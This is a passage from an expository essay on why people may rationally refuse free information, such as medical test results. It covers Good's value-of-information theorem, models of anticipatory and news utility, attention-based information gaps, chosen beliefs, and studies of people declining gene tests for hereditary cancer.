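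value of a signal = decision value − [g(P) − Σₑ P(e) g(Pₑ)]

The decision value is never negative, as Good proved. The term in brackets is the emotional cost of the signal, which is 0.207 for the infallible test. She can always keep to her old plan, so a test can't leave her worse off by more than its emotional cost.

Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". In his crime-novel case, where a plot summary spoils the book, he finds that two assumptions fail. One is, roughly, that learning a fact doesn't change what an act is worth. The patient's table violates this assumption too.

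The other assumption is that the things she might learn form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true. Suppose the reader is 90 per cent confident that she would love the novel. Conditional on any particular villain, she is still 90 per cent confident, because her enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, whoever it may be. But once she has read the summary, her confidence drops almost to zero, whoever the villain turns out to be. Her prior is therefore not the average of her possible posteriors. According to Schwarz, this is because she learns both the plot and that she knows it. Everything she might learn includes this second fact, so the possibilities leave out the case in which she doesn't know the plot.

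The same is true of the patient's belief that she will spend the next few years unsure of her health. If she means to decline the test, she is certain of this, but either result would make it false. Her probability of illness still averages 0.5 across the two results, so it is simplest to treat her health as the state and her belief as part of the outcome, as the table does. Schwarz thinks that what people learn in realistic cases never strictly forms a partition. But the extra fact that a person has learned something matters only if she cares about an outcome that depends on it. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the fact that she knows the forecast doesn't matter in itself.

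Schwarz's example is about suspense, and he doesn't extend it to hope or dread. His three other counterexamples all involve someone who has predicted what the agent will do, so they don't apply to the patient.

### Two meanings of "free"

Wheeler describes the hidden-cost view as Bayesian lore. On this view, supposed exceptions to Good's principle "involve a hidden cost to learning", and once someone spells out the cost, the agent just weighs it against the quality of her choice. Wheeler thinks this view has limits, but the exceptions he gives come from games and imprecise probabilities. He doesn't discuss utility from beliefs, so his article leaves open whether the patient's case is an exception or involves a hidden cost.

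Good's proviso, which Wheeler quotes, is about the cost of "collecting and using" the evidence. The patient's dread comes from having the evidence, so her test has no cost if we read the proviso literally.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, defines cost-free learning more exactly as learning that leaves the agent's available actions and the utilities of outcomes unchanged. He adds that the information then affects only her credences, or degrees of belief. These two descriptions are equivalent for an ordinary agent, because a change in her beliefs alone can't change what an outcome is worth to her. The patient's test fits only the second description, since it changes nothing but beliefs and thereby changes what every outcome is worth. Neth notes that information may have negative utility because it makes a person feel bad, but he sets such cases aside to concentrate on its instrumental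 value.

If "free" means that the signal changes nothing except beliefs, the theorem is false for the patient. If it means that the utility of each outcome stays the same, which is what the proof requires, the theorem is true but doesn't apply to her. The hidden-cost view is therefore right about what Good proved. But someone who holds this view can't cite the theorem as a reason she should have taken the test, because the theorem applies only to free tests.

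Ahmed and Salow note that once "free" excludes all costs, including those of time and opportunity, Good's theorem looks like a platitude. If dread also counts as a cost, the theorem's lesson is only something like "look, unless knowing would upset you more than it would help you", which is true of the patient but close to trivial.

Dread also differs from an ordinary cost such as a fee. Suppose another patient has no feelings about news, but the clinic charges her a fee worth 0.207 for either test. She refuses both the infallible test, which is worth 0.15 to her, and the test that is right eight times in ten, which is worth 0.09. The anxious patient accepts the weaker test because her emotional loss from it is only 0.036. To reproduce the anxious patient's choices, the clinic would need a separate fee for each test and each prior.

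These emotional costs would at least be consistent. After the weaker test, an infallible follow-up has a further emotional cost of 0.171 on average. The two costs add up to 0.207, the same as for going straight to the infallible test, so the patient cannot lower the total by learning in stages. For a curious patient, whose belief utility is p², the cost would be negative because information raises her expected belief utility.

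However, a clinic can waive a fee and still give the patient the same information, but no one can tell her she is ill without making her aware of it. The distress isn't part of the information itself, since her sister could act on the result in secret and improve her plan without upsetting her. A pill that kept her mood at 0.707 whatever she learned would also prevent the distress, and with it she would take the test and get 1.507. This suggests a way to distinguish between two people who refuse the same test. Someone who dislikes the dread would accept the test with the pill, while someone who dislikes knowing would still refuse, because she can't have the information without the thing she dislikes.

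### Paying not to learn

Some theorists use the theorem to judge theories of choice, so it matters what counts as "free". In "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld ask whether a theory of rational decision may ever "require or permit paying not to see cost-free data". In the passage that Neth quotes, they say that if a theory may not do this, the only acceptable one they know is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior whose probabilities add up to one, even over infinitely many possibilities.

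The patient has a single prior over two states, updates correctly and maximizes expected utility, yet she would give up as much as 0.057 to avoid the information, the difference between 1.357 and 1.300. Either she fails the requirement or the data aren't cost-free for her. According to Neth, Kadane and his co-authors discuss in detail cases where fees or the effort of processing information change the utility of outcomes. A reader who counts her dread among such costs will conclude that the data aren't cost-free. The quoted passage compares theories of choice and doesn't address utility from beliefs, so it isn't evidence that Kadane and his co-authors would call her irrational.

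Neth lists several writers who use a similar requirement to argue against rivals of expected-utility theory, some of which allow imprecise probabilities or extra sensitivity to risk. An agent who follows one of these rival theories may refuse a signal because she foresees that it will lead her to a choice she now thinks worse. The patient, by contrast, expects the test to improve her choice and refuses it for a reason unrelated to how she will choose. An argument against the first kind of refusal therefore needs a further premise to apply to hers. Neth himself rejects the requirement, since an agent may reasonably doubt that she will update correctly.

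### Does redescribing outcomes empty the theory?

The hidden-cost view protects the theorem by splitting one outcome, being ill after planning for illness, into two, according to what the patient knew. Baccelli and Mongin (2021) call this kind of redescription a defensive strategy in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* They examine how well it protects the axioms against well-known counterexamples such as the Allais paradox, in which many people make two choices between gambles that together violate expected-utility theory.

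If every refusal of free information can be attributed to a hidden cost, no behaviour could conflict with Good's theorem. Someone who refuses a free forecast before a picnic, even because of an arithmetic mistake, could be said to dislike forecasts. The same strategy can explain away cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. Her preferences are no longer cyclic if an apple chosen over a banana counts as a different outcome from an apple turned down for a cherry.

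Some philosophers accept the strategy anyway. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that Richard Bradley largely endorses it in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. In another post, Schwarz says he would try to keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. By that standard, a model that includes beliefs in its outcomes is worth having if it still rules out some choices.

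Caplin and Leahy's model can be refuted, because it keeps the substitution axiom for lotteries over states of mind. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin and tells the patient the truth if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The coin toss is worth the average of 1.300 and 1.357 to her, about 1.329. However her feelings depend on her beliefs, she must rank it between the infallible test and no test. A strict preference for the coin toss over both would refute the model. She may still prefer the test that is right eight times in ten to both, as this patient does, because it leaves her in states of mind that neither the infallible test nor no test can produce.

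The axiom also ties together choices made at different priors. All of a person's choices among tests have to come from a single curve K, where K(p) is the total value of living with belief p and planning accordingly. Take someone who turns down the eight-in-ten test when her chance of being well is 0.5, and who would turn down an infallible test if her chance were 0.8 or 0.2. These refusals mean that

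K(0.5) > ½K(0.8) + ½K(0.2) > ½K(1) + ½K(0)

so she must also refuse the infallible test at 0.5. An observer could check this by offering a follow-up test to people who have already had a weaker one. The model also makes her indifferent between hearing the truth in one visit and hearing it in two visits on the same afternoon, if only her belief at the end of the day affects the wait. A patient who wants the doctor to break the news in stages doesn't fit this version of it.

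These restrictions apply to patterns of choice. Some curve will explain any single refusal, with very few exceptions, such as the patient who can expect nothing better from ignorance than from the worst diagnosis. The charge of emptiness is therefore fair against someone who cites dread after the fact to explain one visit that a patient didn't make, but not against the model as a whole.

Including feelings in outcomes may also be unwieldy. Schwarz cites Mongin and Baccelli's view that it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and accepts that they may be right. Regret depends on what the person would have got from the options she rejected, so each outcome would have to include all those results. Anticipation is easier to handle because the patient's outcome needs only one extra number, her probability of being well.

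One way to limit redescription is to treat two outcomes as different only if a person could reasonably prefer one to the other. This rule would not separate the two kinds of apple unless the person can say why the rejected fruit matters. It would split the patient's outcome only if it is reasonable for her to care what she believes, so whether the information has a real hidden cost for her depends partly on whether her preference is rational.

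### Is it reasonable to care about one's own beliefs?

Kornhauser's standard case of deliberate ignorance is Liza, who has a relative with Huntington's disease and decides not to find out whether she carries the gene. The main defence of Liza is that feelings are real consequences. Years of dread are as much a part of her life as years of back pain, and if she cares about them, a table of outcomes that leaves them out is wrong. Expected-utility theory is about how to pursue what she wants, and it doesn't require her to want only money and health.

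A critic could answer that dread isn't like back pain, because it can be out of proportion to what it is about. The patient whose belief utility is √p gets half as much comfort from a 0.25 chance of being well as from certainty. If her feelings were proportional to the probabilities, as the critic thinks they should be, her belief utility would be linear and she would have no emotional reason to refuse any test. But this is a criticism of her feelings, and she might agree with it. It can still be sensible for someone with an excessive fear of flying to take the train. The patient can't choose how her mood responds to her beliefs, and given how it does respond, she does better without the test.

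The stronger objection is that people should base their beliefs on evidence rather than comfort. Pettigrew describes a 1997 result by the philosopher Graham Oddie, a counterpart of Good's theorem for people who want accurate beliefs. It shows that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's credences and often raises it. A common score for inaccuracy is the square of the distance between the credence and the truth, which is 1 if the patient is well and 0 if she is ill. At a credence of 0.5, her score is 0.25 either way. She expects the eight-in-ten test to reduce it to 0.16 and the infallible test to reduce it to zero. If she refuses to be tested, she chooses to keep a belief that she expects to be less accurate, about something that matters to her.

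Nobody has a duty to be as accurate as possible about everything, though, and a person who never looks up the height of a distant hill has done nothing wrong. The accuracy-seeker also cares about her own beliefs. If her penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance between her credence and the truth, a credence of p has expected value −p(1 − p), the same curve as for the patient who found uncertainty itself hard to bear. Merely valuing one's beliefs in their own right can't be irrational unless wanting them to be accurate is irrational too. The critic has to say that only some features of a belief may count, and can argue that only a belief's accuracy, which depends on how it compares with the truth, gives a reason to want it over another. Comfort would then not count, because it depends on the belief alone.

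This argument is convincing about what a person should believe given her evidence, but less so about which evidence she should collect. Pettigrew observes that epistemologists have usually treated rules about inquiry as practical, although recent writers dispute this. If the rules are practical, her feelings count along with her other interests.

### Declining evidence and believing against it

The philosopher Mona Simion, whose work Pettigrew discusses, is among those who want a stricter rule. She worries that a racist who shuts out all contrary evidence will count as justified if we assess him only on the evidence he has. On her account, a person has an epistemic duty to believe something if sufficient and undefeated evidence for it is available to her, whether or not she has collected it.

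Pettigrew suggests that evidence is available when the cost of gathering it is very small and the expected utility of gathering it greatly outweighs that cost. He doesn't apply this to feelings, but whether the patient has a duty to take the test depends on whether they count. If only the clinic's charges matter, the test is free and improves her plan by 0.15, so its result is available and she fails in her duty. If dread counts, the test's cost of 0.207 exceeds its benefit of 0.15, and she has no such duty. Simion's examples include people whose ignorance leads them to treat others badly. The patient's ignorance mostly affects herself, and her case for avoiding the test would be weaker if the disease were infectious.

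One of Simion's examples shows the difference between refusing evidence and mishandling it. Anna, an expert on the geography of Glasgow, tells George that the station is to the right, but he doesn't believe her because he thinks women are not to be trusted. Pettigrew points out that George may have responded to her words exactly as he should given his prior, in which case the fault lies in the prior. George has heard the evidence and gives it almost no weight, whereas the patient doesn't want to hear her test result because she would give it full weight.

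Suppose a person with one parent affected by Huntington's disease declines the test and still puts her chance of not having inherited the mutation at 0.5. Her evidence supports that belief. She would be mistaken if she treated the lack of bad news as good news and raised her estimate to 0.7, or if she developed symptoms and explained them away. Either mistake would improve her mood, but the defence of declining a test doesn't justify either one. Models in which people choose comfortable beliefs therefore need a separate defence.

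The patient may also learn the result against her will, if a nurse mentions it by accident. Pettigrew asks what people should do with evidence they would rather not have received, and finds no satisfactory general answer. For the agent who glanced at the unmarked clock, the new credences are a worse guide to betting than the old ones, so she should act on the old ones. The patient's case is easier because her evidence is true and she can tell exactly what it is, so both her earlier and her later credences favour acting on it. If the nurse has told her that she is ill, planning for illness gives her 0.3, while carrying on as if she hadn't heard gives her nothing.

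## Which feature of a belief matters: its level, its change or the attention it draws?

One patient has just learned that she is ill, and another has known for ten years that she has the same illness. In Caplin and Leahy's model, both are in the same state of mind because they face the same future with the same certainty. Most people would expect the newly informed patient to feel worse this week. Some economists therefore model the feeling as depending on the change in a belief instead of its level, and others on how much a person thinks about the subject. These theories make different predictions about which tests a patient will accept and when.

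### One utility for each belief

In a level model such as Caplin and Leahy's, each belief has one utility, u(q), where q is the patient's probability of being well. The value of a test is the average of u over the beliefs it may leave her with. Her prior determines which beliefs she may reach and how likely each one is, but not the utility of each belief. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, ask whether any such u, with correct updating, can account for the sources that people seem to choose. Their u may include the value of the best plan at each belief, so it covers Good's agent as well as the anxious patient.

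Eliaz and Spiegler point out that, because a linear term in u has no effect on choices among tests, people with opposite desires can make the same choices. Suppose one patient has belief utility √q and another has √q − 2q. Certainty of illness is worth 0 to both, but certainty of health is worth 1 to the first and −1 to the second. The first would rather be certain of health and the second of illness, yet they accept and refuse the same tests. Similarly, a left-wing and a right-wing reader with opposite hopes about the world could buy the same newspaper. This conflicts with George Akerlof and William Dickens's 1982 claim that people pick sources likely to confirm the beliefs they desire.

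The result limits what an observer can infer from choices among tests, but other choices usually supply the missing information. A patient who pays for treatment, for example, shows that she wants to be well. The problem is more serious where other choices reveal little. In Eliaz and Spiegler's example, a patient's disease will leave her with either a short life of good quality or a long one of poor quality, and her choice of tests can't show which she hopes for.

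They also consider a patient who wants the full truth when she is fairly sure she is well and avoids it when she is fairly sure she is ill. Their theorem on this point, to which Schweizer and Szech replied, has a short proof. Subtracting from u the straight line joining its two ends makes certainty of health and certainty of illness both worth 0, and it changes none of her choices. An infallible test always leaves her certain of one or the other, so it is then worth 0 at every prior.

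Suppose that a patient with a 0.01 chance of being well thinks that no test is better than the infallible one. Another test gives an unclear result to every healthy person and to one ill person in 99, and tells the rest that they are ill. An unclear result would raise her chance of being well to 0.5. Since she doesn't prefer this test to the infallible one, u(0.5) cannot be above 0. Other tests could move people who are nearly sure they are ill to any other belief, so if no such person prefers another test to the infallible one, u is nowhere above 0. No test is then better than the infallible one at any prior, even for people who are probably well.

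The theorem compares the infallible test with every other option, including no test, so the level model is less restricted than it might seem. Let u(q) = 2q − 3q² + 2q³, which rises with q and is concave below 0.5 and convex above it.

| Chance of being well | No test | Infallible test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| 0.2 | 0.296 | 0.200 |

This person takes the test when she is probably well and refuses it when she is probably ill. The theorem still holds, because when her chance of being healthy is 0.8, she would prefer a gentler test that leaves her either certain of health or with a 0.2 chance of it. That test is worth 0.824 to her. The level model therefore can't describe people who, when confident they are well, prefer full information to every partial version of it. But a patient's choice between the standard test and no test doesn't show whether she is such a person.

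Eliaz and Spiegler's example of biased sources is harder for the level model to handle. A student thinks her thesis is probably good. A lenient adviser praises every good thesis and also one bad thesis in ten. A tough adviser criticizes every bad thesis and also one good thesis in ten. Suppose that whenever her confidence that the thesis is good is above 0.5, she prefers the lenient adviser to one who always tells the truth, and the truthful one to the tough one.

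If she starts at 0.52 and the lenient adviser praises her, her belief rises to about 0.92. If she starts at 0.991 and the tough adviser criticizes her, it falls to about 0.92. Again set the utility of both certainties to 0. If she prefers the lenient adviser to the truthful one in the first case, u(0.92) must be positive. If she prefers the truthful adviser to the tough one in the second, u(0.92) must be negative, so no u fits both preferences. The conflict arises because the level model gives a belief of 0.92 the same utility whether it rose or fell to that level.

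Eliaz and Spiegler discuss three ways to change the model: no longer averaging utilities by their probabilities, letting utility depend on the prior as well as the posterior, or dropping the assumption of correct updating. They prefer the third, but other economists have pursued the first two.

### Risks that look different from a distance

In Epstein's *Living with Risk* (2008), a person may value the same gamble differently depending on how long she has to wait to learn its outcome. The risk is immediate if she will learn the outcome next period and delayed if she will learn it later, even though the payment comes on the same date in both cases.

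Suppose that health is worth 1 and illness 0 to Epstein's agent, and that a delayed chance p of health is worth p. An immediate chance p is worth 3p² − 2p³, as if she exaggerated both good and bad odds when the answer was close. A 0.8 chance is worth 0.896 if she learns the answer soon and 0.8 if she learns it later, so she wants the test. A 0.2 chance is worth 0.104 if she learns the answer soon and 0.2 if she learns it later, so she would rather not know. In general, she seeks information about a gamble if she is more averse to it as a delayed risk than as an immediate one.

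Epstein derives values like these from rank-dependent utility, a theory of risk in which people distort probabilities before using them as weights. He offers this as an answer to Eliaz and Spiegler, who had doubted that anyone could justify a particular departure from expected utility here. However, he compares only full information with none, and the level model can also produce a reversal in that comparison, as the curve above did. His model does add a link between a person's attitude to news and her later choices.

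The link comes from an axiom he calls Expected Stationarity. The agent expects that, one period before a risk resolves, she will value it as she now values other risks that resolve in one period. Take a lottery ticket with a 0.2 chance of a prize worth 1, drawn two periods from now. It is worth 0.2 to her today, so she would turn down a sure 0.15 for it. Next period, with the draw one period away, the ticket will be worth 0.104 to her, and she will sell it for 0.15. She can foresee this, so she would pay today to prevent the sale.

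When the odds are good, she instead wants to commit to giving up the risk. Suppose her house has a 0.8 chance of escaping damage, and full insurance would leave her with a sure 0.85. Today the uninsured house is worth 0.8 to her, so she would insure it. Next period it will be worth 0.896 and she will no longer want the insurance, so she wants to commit to it now. Epstein proves that someone who seeks information about a risk never wants to commit to keeping it, and that someone who avoids information about a risk never wants to commit to giving it up.

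Kreps and Porteus's agent never pays for commitment of either kind. She also cares about when she learns things, and her rankings of gambles with fixed dates can be identical to those of Epstein's agent. The two agents differ when a choice is left for later. Kreps and Porteus's ticket-holder would still value her ticket at 0.2 next period, although she now values any other 0.2 chance one period from its draw at 0.104. Epstein finds this implausible if her concern about timing comes from hope or anxiety, which should fade as the draw approaches. He doesn't object to the model when people want early news for other reasons, such as planning.

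He also denies that wanting commitment makes his agent irrational. Someone may prefer coffee when there is sugar and orange juice when there isn't. Neither preference is a mistake, and if she knows that the sugar will run out, she has good reason to drink the coffee now instead of postponing her choice. He treats the length of the wait as part of the gamble, just as sugar is part of the drink.

The evidence for the two sets of values is weak, and Epstein says it doesn't settle whether the pattern above is real. Researchers have measured how people distort probabilities, but a test of the pattern would have to compare short and long waits for the same gamble with the same payment date. Epstein also leaves out biased newspapers because he suspects that people choose them for reasons other than anxiety, such as wanting to confirm what they already think.

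### Feeling the change in a belief

Utility that depends on the prior has a more direct claim to explain the newly informed patient, since it can count the shock. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, make utility in period t the sum of ordinary utility from consumption and a response to news:

uₜ = m(cₜ) + Σ γ(t, τ) · n(new belief about period τ | old belief about period τ)

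The sum runs over the present period and all later ones. The news-utility function n compares the person's current belief with the one she held at the start of the period, and it counts losses more heavily than gains. The weight γ(t, τ) is 1 for news about the present and may be smaller for news about the distant future.

Kőszegi and Rabin compare the old and new beliefs percentile by percentile. Suppose someone expected either 0 or 100 minutes with a film star, both equally likely, and now expects either 20 or 80. She feels a gain because the worse case improved and a loss because the better case declined. The patient has only two possible outcomes, so her gain or loss depends only on the change in her probability of being well. Assume that a rise of x in this probability raises her utility by x and a fall of x lowers it by 2x.

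A patient who goes from a 0.5 probability of illness to certainty loses 1 unit of utility in the week she hears, while one who has known for years loses nothing. A patient who starts at the same 0.5 and learns she is healthy gains 0.5 units, a relief that Caplin and Leahy's model leaves out. The student whose belief is now 0.92 feels a large gain if it was 0.52 before and a loss if it was 0.991.

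The same news is worse to receive in two steps than in one. For example, the patient, whose belief starts at 0.5, might first have the test that is right eight times in ten and then, a month later, the infallible one.

| First result | Truth | Chance | Utility in two steps | Utility in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Well | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | Ill | 0.1 | 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3 | −1.0 |
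| Bad | Well | 0.1 | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Ill | 0.4 | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | | | −0.31 | −0.25 |

The two columns differ only in the rows where the first result points the wrong way. In those rows her belief moves 0.3 in one direction and then back, and since a fall hurts twice as much as a rise pleases, this extra movement lowers her utility by 0.3. It happens with probability 0.2, which accounts for the difference of 0.06. As long as her response is proportional to the size of the change, splitting news up can never help her on average. In the level model, by contrast, the emotional losses from the two tests add up to the loss from taking the infallible test straight away. Kőszegi and Rabin connect their result to experiments in which people value an asset less if they will hear more often how it is doing.

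The month between the tests matters because the model would count only the total change if both results came on the same afternoon. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people fully absorb each period's news by the start of the next, but they do not specify how long that takes for a medical diagnosis.

Their agent also prefers to get unavoidable news early. The disease will eventually become apparent, and if the patient learns the truth only then, she will lose 0.25 in utility on average. If news about the distant future has a weight of 0.9, learning the truth now reduces that loss to 0.225. Taking only the weaker test is worse for her than waiting, because she loses 0.135 now and 0.16 later, a total of 0.295. So she accepts the full truth but refuses partial news, as Kőszegi's job seeker did. If the weight were below 0.6, she would prefer even the weaker test to no news now.

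At prior p, learning the full truth when the disease appears lowers her utility by p(1 − p), and learning it now lowers it by γ times as much, so she wants the full truth early at every prior. The model therefore poorly explains why someone would refuse a test for Huntington's disease, since she would learn the truth from her symptoms anyway. It would explain her refusal if she might otherwise never find out, or if she discounted later pain heavily, but Kőszegi and Rabin's model doesn't include such discounting. They also say that how distance in time affects the impact of news is largely unexplored.

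Eliaz and Spiegler had raised three objections to utility that depends on the prior. First, people with opposite hopes may still choose the same tests. This holds for news utility when the response is proportional, because rises and falls in belief balance on average, so someone who hoped for the opposite outcome would lose the same amount from any given test. Second, today's prior is yesterday's posterior, so it isn't clear which earlier belief should count. Kőszegi and Rabin assume it is the belief from the previous period. Third, no choice can show whether a person would rather reach a given belief from one prior or from another, because she never chooses her prior. This is true of a single test, but news utility also ranks sequences of tests from the same prior, as in the table, and an experimenter can let people choose between such sequences.

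### Pieces of good news and pieces of bad news

Kőszegi and Rabin's conclusion about piecemeal news depends on people responding to news in proportion to its size. Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, assume instead that each additional unit of good or bad news matters less than the one before, so two small pieces have more effect than one piece of the same total size. People in their model have no preference for early or late news as such, which isolates the effect of splitting news up.

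One of their examples is a televised debate in which candidate A loses if she makes a single gaffe. Suppose she has an even chance of getting through each half without one, so her chance of winning is 0.25. A viewer's pleasure from a rise in the chance of her preferred result is the square root of the rise, and her displeasure from a fall is twice the square root of the fall. The viewer can watch live or read the result the next morning.

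| Viewer | Watches live | Reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of A | −0.43 | −0.53 |
| Supporter of B | −0.43 | −0.06 |

A's supporter would rather watch than read the result. If her candidate wins, she gets two separate pieces of good news, and if her candidate makes a gaffe, she gets the bad news all at once. B's supporter would rather read the result, because if she watched, news of a defeat would reach her in pieces. The two viewers choose different sources because they hope for opposite outcomes, and level models do not predict this difference from hopes alone.

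Duraj and He prove that someone like B's supporter always does better learning only the result. Someone like A's supporter does better watching, as long as her aversion to losses isn't too strong. With the numbers above, she would still watch if a fall hurt four times as much as an equal rise pleased her. Someone can therefore avoid news without wanting to avoid the truth. Duraj and He describe a job applicant who will hear of a rejection only on Friday but could get an offer on any weekday. Each day of silence is slightly bad news, so she sets a filter to hold all the firm's emails until Friday afternoon.

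The same assumption creates a problem for a kind doctor. Suppose he knows his patient is ill, she puts her chance of being well at 0.25, and she will learn the truth next week. A hopeful message would raise her belief to 0.5 if she trusted it. If rises and falls of equal size matter equally to her, telling her the truth now lowers her utility by 0.5. The hopeful message raises it by 0.5 this week and lowers it by 0.707 next week, a net loss of 0.207, so he is tempted to send it. Because she knows he is tempted, she discounts whatever he says.

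Duraj and He show that if the patient has little or no aversion to losses, no message from such a doctor makes her better off than silence. Stronger loss aversion can restore his credibility. If a fall in her hopes hurts three times as much as an equal rise pleases, the false hope lowers her utility by 1.62 in total and the truth lowers it by 1.5, so he no longer gains by misleading her in this way. A patient who takes bad news harder may therefore end up better off, because her doctor can give her believable good news in stages.

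### Questions that take up attention

A person can go for months without thinking about a test and then find that she has to know the result. Neither the level of her belief nor its latest change explains this. In *Information Gaps*, Golman and Loewenstein (2018) add attention to the theory, so that utility depends on material payoffs, beliefs and how much attention the person gives to those beliefs. An information gap is a specific question that she is aware of but cannot answer.

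A formula much simpler than theirs shows how this works. Let the patient's feeling about her health be

−w [(1 − q) + q(1 − q)]

where w is the attention she gives the question. The term 1 − q is how unpleasant it is to think about an illness she may have, and q(1 − q) is the discomfort of not knowing. Finding out removes the discomfort, but bad news may also make her think about her health much more. Suppose that w is 0.6 while she is uninformed and would be 1 if she learned that she was ill. If she learned that she was well, the feeling would be 0 however much she thought about it.

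If she has a 0.8 chance of being well, not knowing is worth −0.216 and knowing is worth −0.2 on average, so she asks for the result. If she has a 0.2 chance, not knowing is worth −0.576 and knowing is worth −0.8, so she avoids it. But if a friend's diagnosis has just raised her attention from 0.6 to 0.9, not knowing becomes worth −0.864 and she wants the result. Her beliefs and tastes haven't changed, but she can no longer ignore the question, so the answer would add less to her worry.

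The same person can be curious about a quiz question whose answer doesn't matter to her. Neither answer is unpleasant to think about, so her only discomfort is not knowing, and finding out removes it. One person can therefore show both curiosity and avoidance, even if her utility curve has the same shape for quizzes and medicine.

Attention also affects what we can infer from people's choices. In a level model, the linear term 1 − q drops out of every comparison between tests. In an attention model it remains, because learning changes the weight that multiplies it. How pleasant a subject is to think about can then affect whether a person asks about it, as Akerlof and Dickens expected.

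Nobody directly observes w, the weight on attention, so the theory can explain any choice if an observer may set w after seeing what the patient did. The theory becomes testable when something other than the choice fixes w, such as how recently the question came up. In experiments on this point, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021, *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*) found that people were more inclined to seek information when the question was fresh, when it seemed important and when they expected good news.

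### Choosing what to believe

All these agents update correctly and influence their beliefs only by choosing what to hear. Eliaz and Spiegler thought the assumption of correct updating should be dropped, and illustrated this with a person who treats every test as infallible. Suppose she gets utility √q from believing she is healthy with probability q, and her prior is 0.5. Her utility without a test is 0.707, so she accepts any test with more than a 0.707 chance of good news, however unreliable it is. A test that clears every healthy person and half of the ill ones has a 0.75 chance of giving her good news, so she takes it. She refuses an infallible test, which would give her good news only half the time. Her choices among tests reveal how much she values each belief, which a correct updater's choices could not.

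In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people in effect choose their beliefs. In an earlier version of the model, as Eliaz and Spiegler describe it, utility in each period is the sum of physical utility and utility from anticipation. A false belief may be worth having because it feels better, but the agent must then act on it. Kőszegi and Rabin describe the trade-off as one between beliefs that make people feel better and beliefs that help them choose well.

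Suppose the patient's true chance of being well is 0.3, believing that chance to be q is worth √q to her, and she must plan for whichever state she thinks is more likely. If she believes the chance is exactly 0.5, she can choose either plan. The totals below leave out her health, which her belief doesn't affect.

| Belief she adopts | Her plan | Total if a fitting plan is worth 0.3 | Total if it is worth 1 |
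|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | For illness | 0.758 | 1.248 |
| 0.5 | For illness | 0.917 | 1.407 |
| 1 | For health | 1.090 | 1.300 |

If the plan matters little, she convinces herself that she is well. If it matters more, she stops at 0.5, the most comfortable belief that still lets her plan for illness. The harm from acting on a false belief therefore limits her self-deception, but this trade-off does not limit beliefs that affect no action.

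The accurate belief is never the best one in the table. This would usually be true even if she could adjust her plan gradually. Suppose that an error of size d in her belief makes her plan worse by kd² and adds ad to her comfort. A very small error then does almost no harm to the plan, and her best error is a/(2k). If the plan becomes twice as important, her optimism halves but doesn't disappear.

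An agent who can choose her beliefs has no emotional reason to refuse a free test, provided that she can still believe what she likes afterwards. She chooses her belief as she chooses her plan, and the utility of each combination of belief, plan and health is the same whether or not she has seen the result. Good's theorem requires this condition, so it applies to her. She would refuse the test only if a clear result limited what she could bring herself to believe. Self-deception and refusing information are therefore to some extent substitutes, and people who are bad at deceiving themselves have more reason to refuse information.

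Most patients would probably find an infallible test result hard to disbelieve, which suggests that the harm from bad plans is not the only limit on which beliefs people can choose. The patient would also have to choose her beliefs without noticing, while still weighing the consequences correctly. If she noticed that she had adopted a belief because it was comfortable, she would have a reason to stop believing it.

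Leaving aside any use she has for the news, the models make these predictions:

| Model | Early news | Partial news | Effect of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of belief | Welcome if u is convex, unwelcome if it is concave | Less painful than full news if u is concave; the same total cost in stages as at once | Sets which beliefs she may reach, but not how any belief feels |
| Epstein's model | Welcome if a risk looks better with a short wait than a long one | Not covered; the comparison is between full news and none | Can make her seek news when prospects are good and avoid it when they are bad |
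| News utility, proportional response | Welcome if the truth will come out anyway and distant news hurts less | Worse than the same news at once | Determines whether a belief is a gain or a loss |
| News utility, diminishing sensitivity | No preference for early or late | Good news can be better in pieces; bad news is better at once | Determines the size of each gain or loss |
| Information gaps | Welcome if the question already holds her attention, unwelcome if the answer would make her dwell on something bad | Depends on how much attention each piece attracts | Better prospects make her more willing to ask |
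| Chosen beliefs | No objection, if she can still believe what she likes | No objection, on the same condition | True odds set the cost of optimism |

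## Do people avoid information because of how knowing would feel?

People who refuse a test rarely explain why. CancerNetwork describes a man with three daughters in their thirties who did not want the result of his test for BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. His daughters wanted theirs, and none of them turned out to be a carrier. His doctor learned his reason six months later. He had always believed that his uncle was his biological father, and he had guessed, correctly, that the test could settle the question. He may well have refused because of how knowing would feel, but an economist who saw only his choice would have wrongly attributed it to fear of cancer.

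In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) call avoidance active if the person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would decline it even if it were free. This excludes people who have never heard of a test or who decline it only because they cannot afford it. It does not exclude people who distrust the test, fear their insurer's response, want to avoid a duty the result would create, expect to regret having asked, or keep putting the test off. A study therefore supports the emotional account only to the extent that it rules out these other reasons.

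### Gene tests for cancer

The psychologist Caryn Lerman and colleagues offered gene-test results to 396 members of families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, and 227 (57 per cent) accepted. Later figures are similar. In *Communication processes about predictive genetic testing within high-risk breast cancer families* (2021), 79 carriers of BRCA mutations said that they had told their relatives at risk, but that only 45.6 per cent of those relatives had then been tested. In focus groups, the reasons given for not testing included anxiety, as well as doubts about the benefit of testing and about being at risk at all, especially among men.

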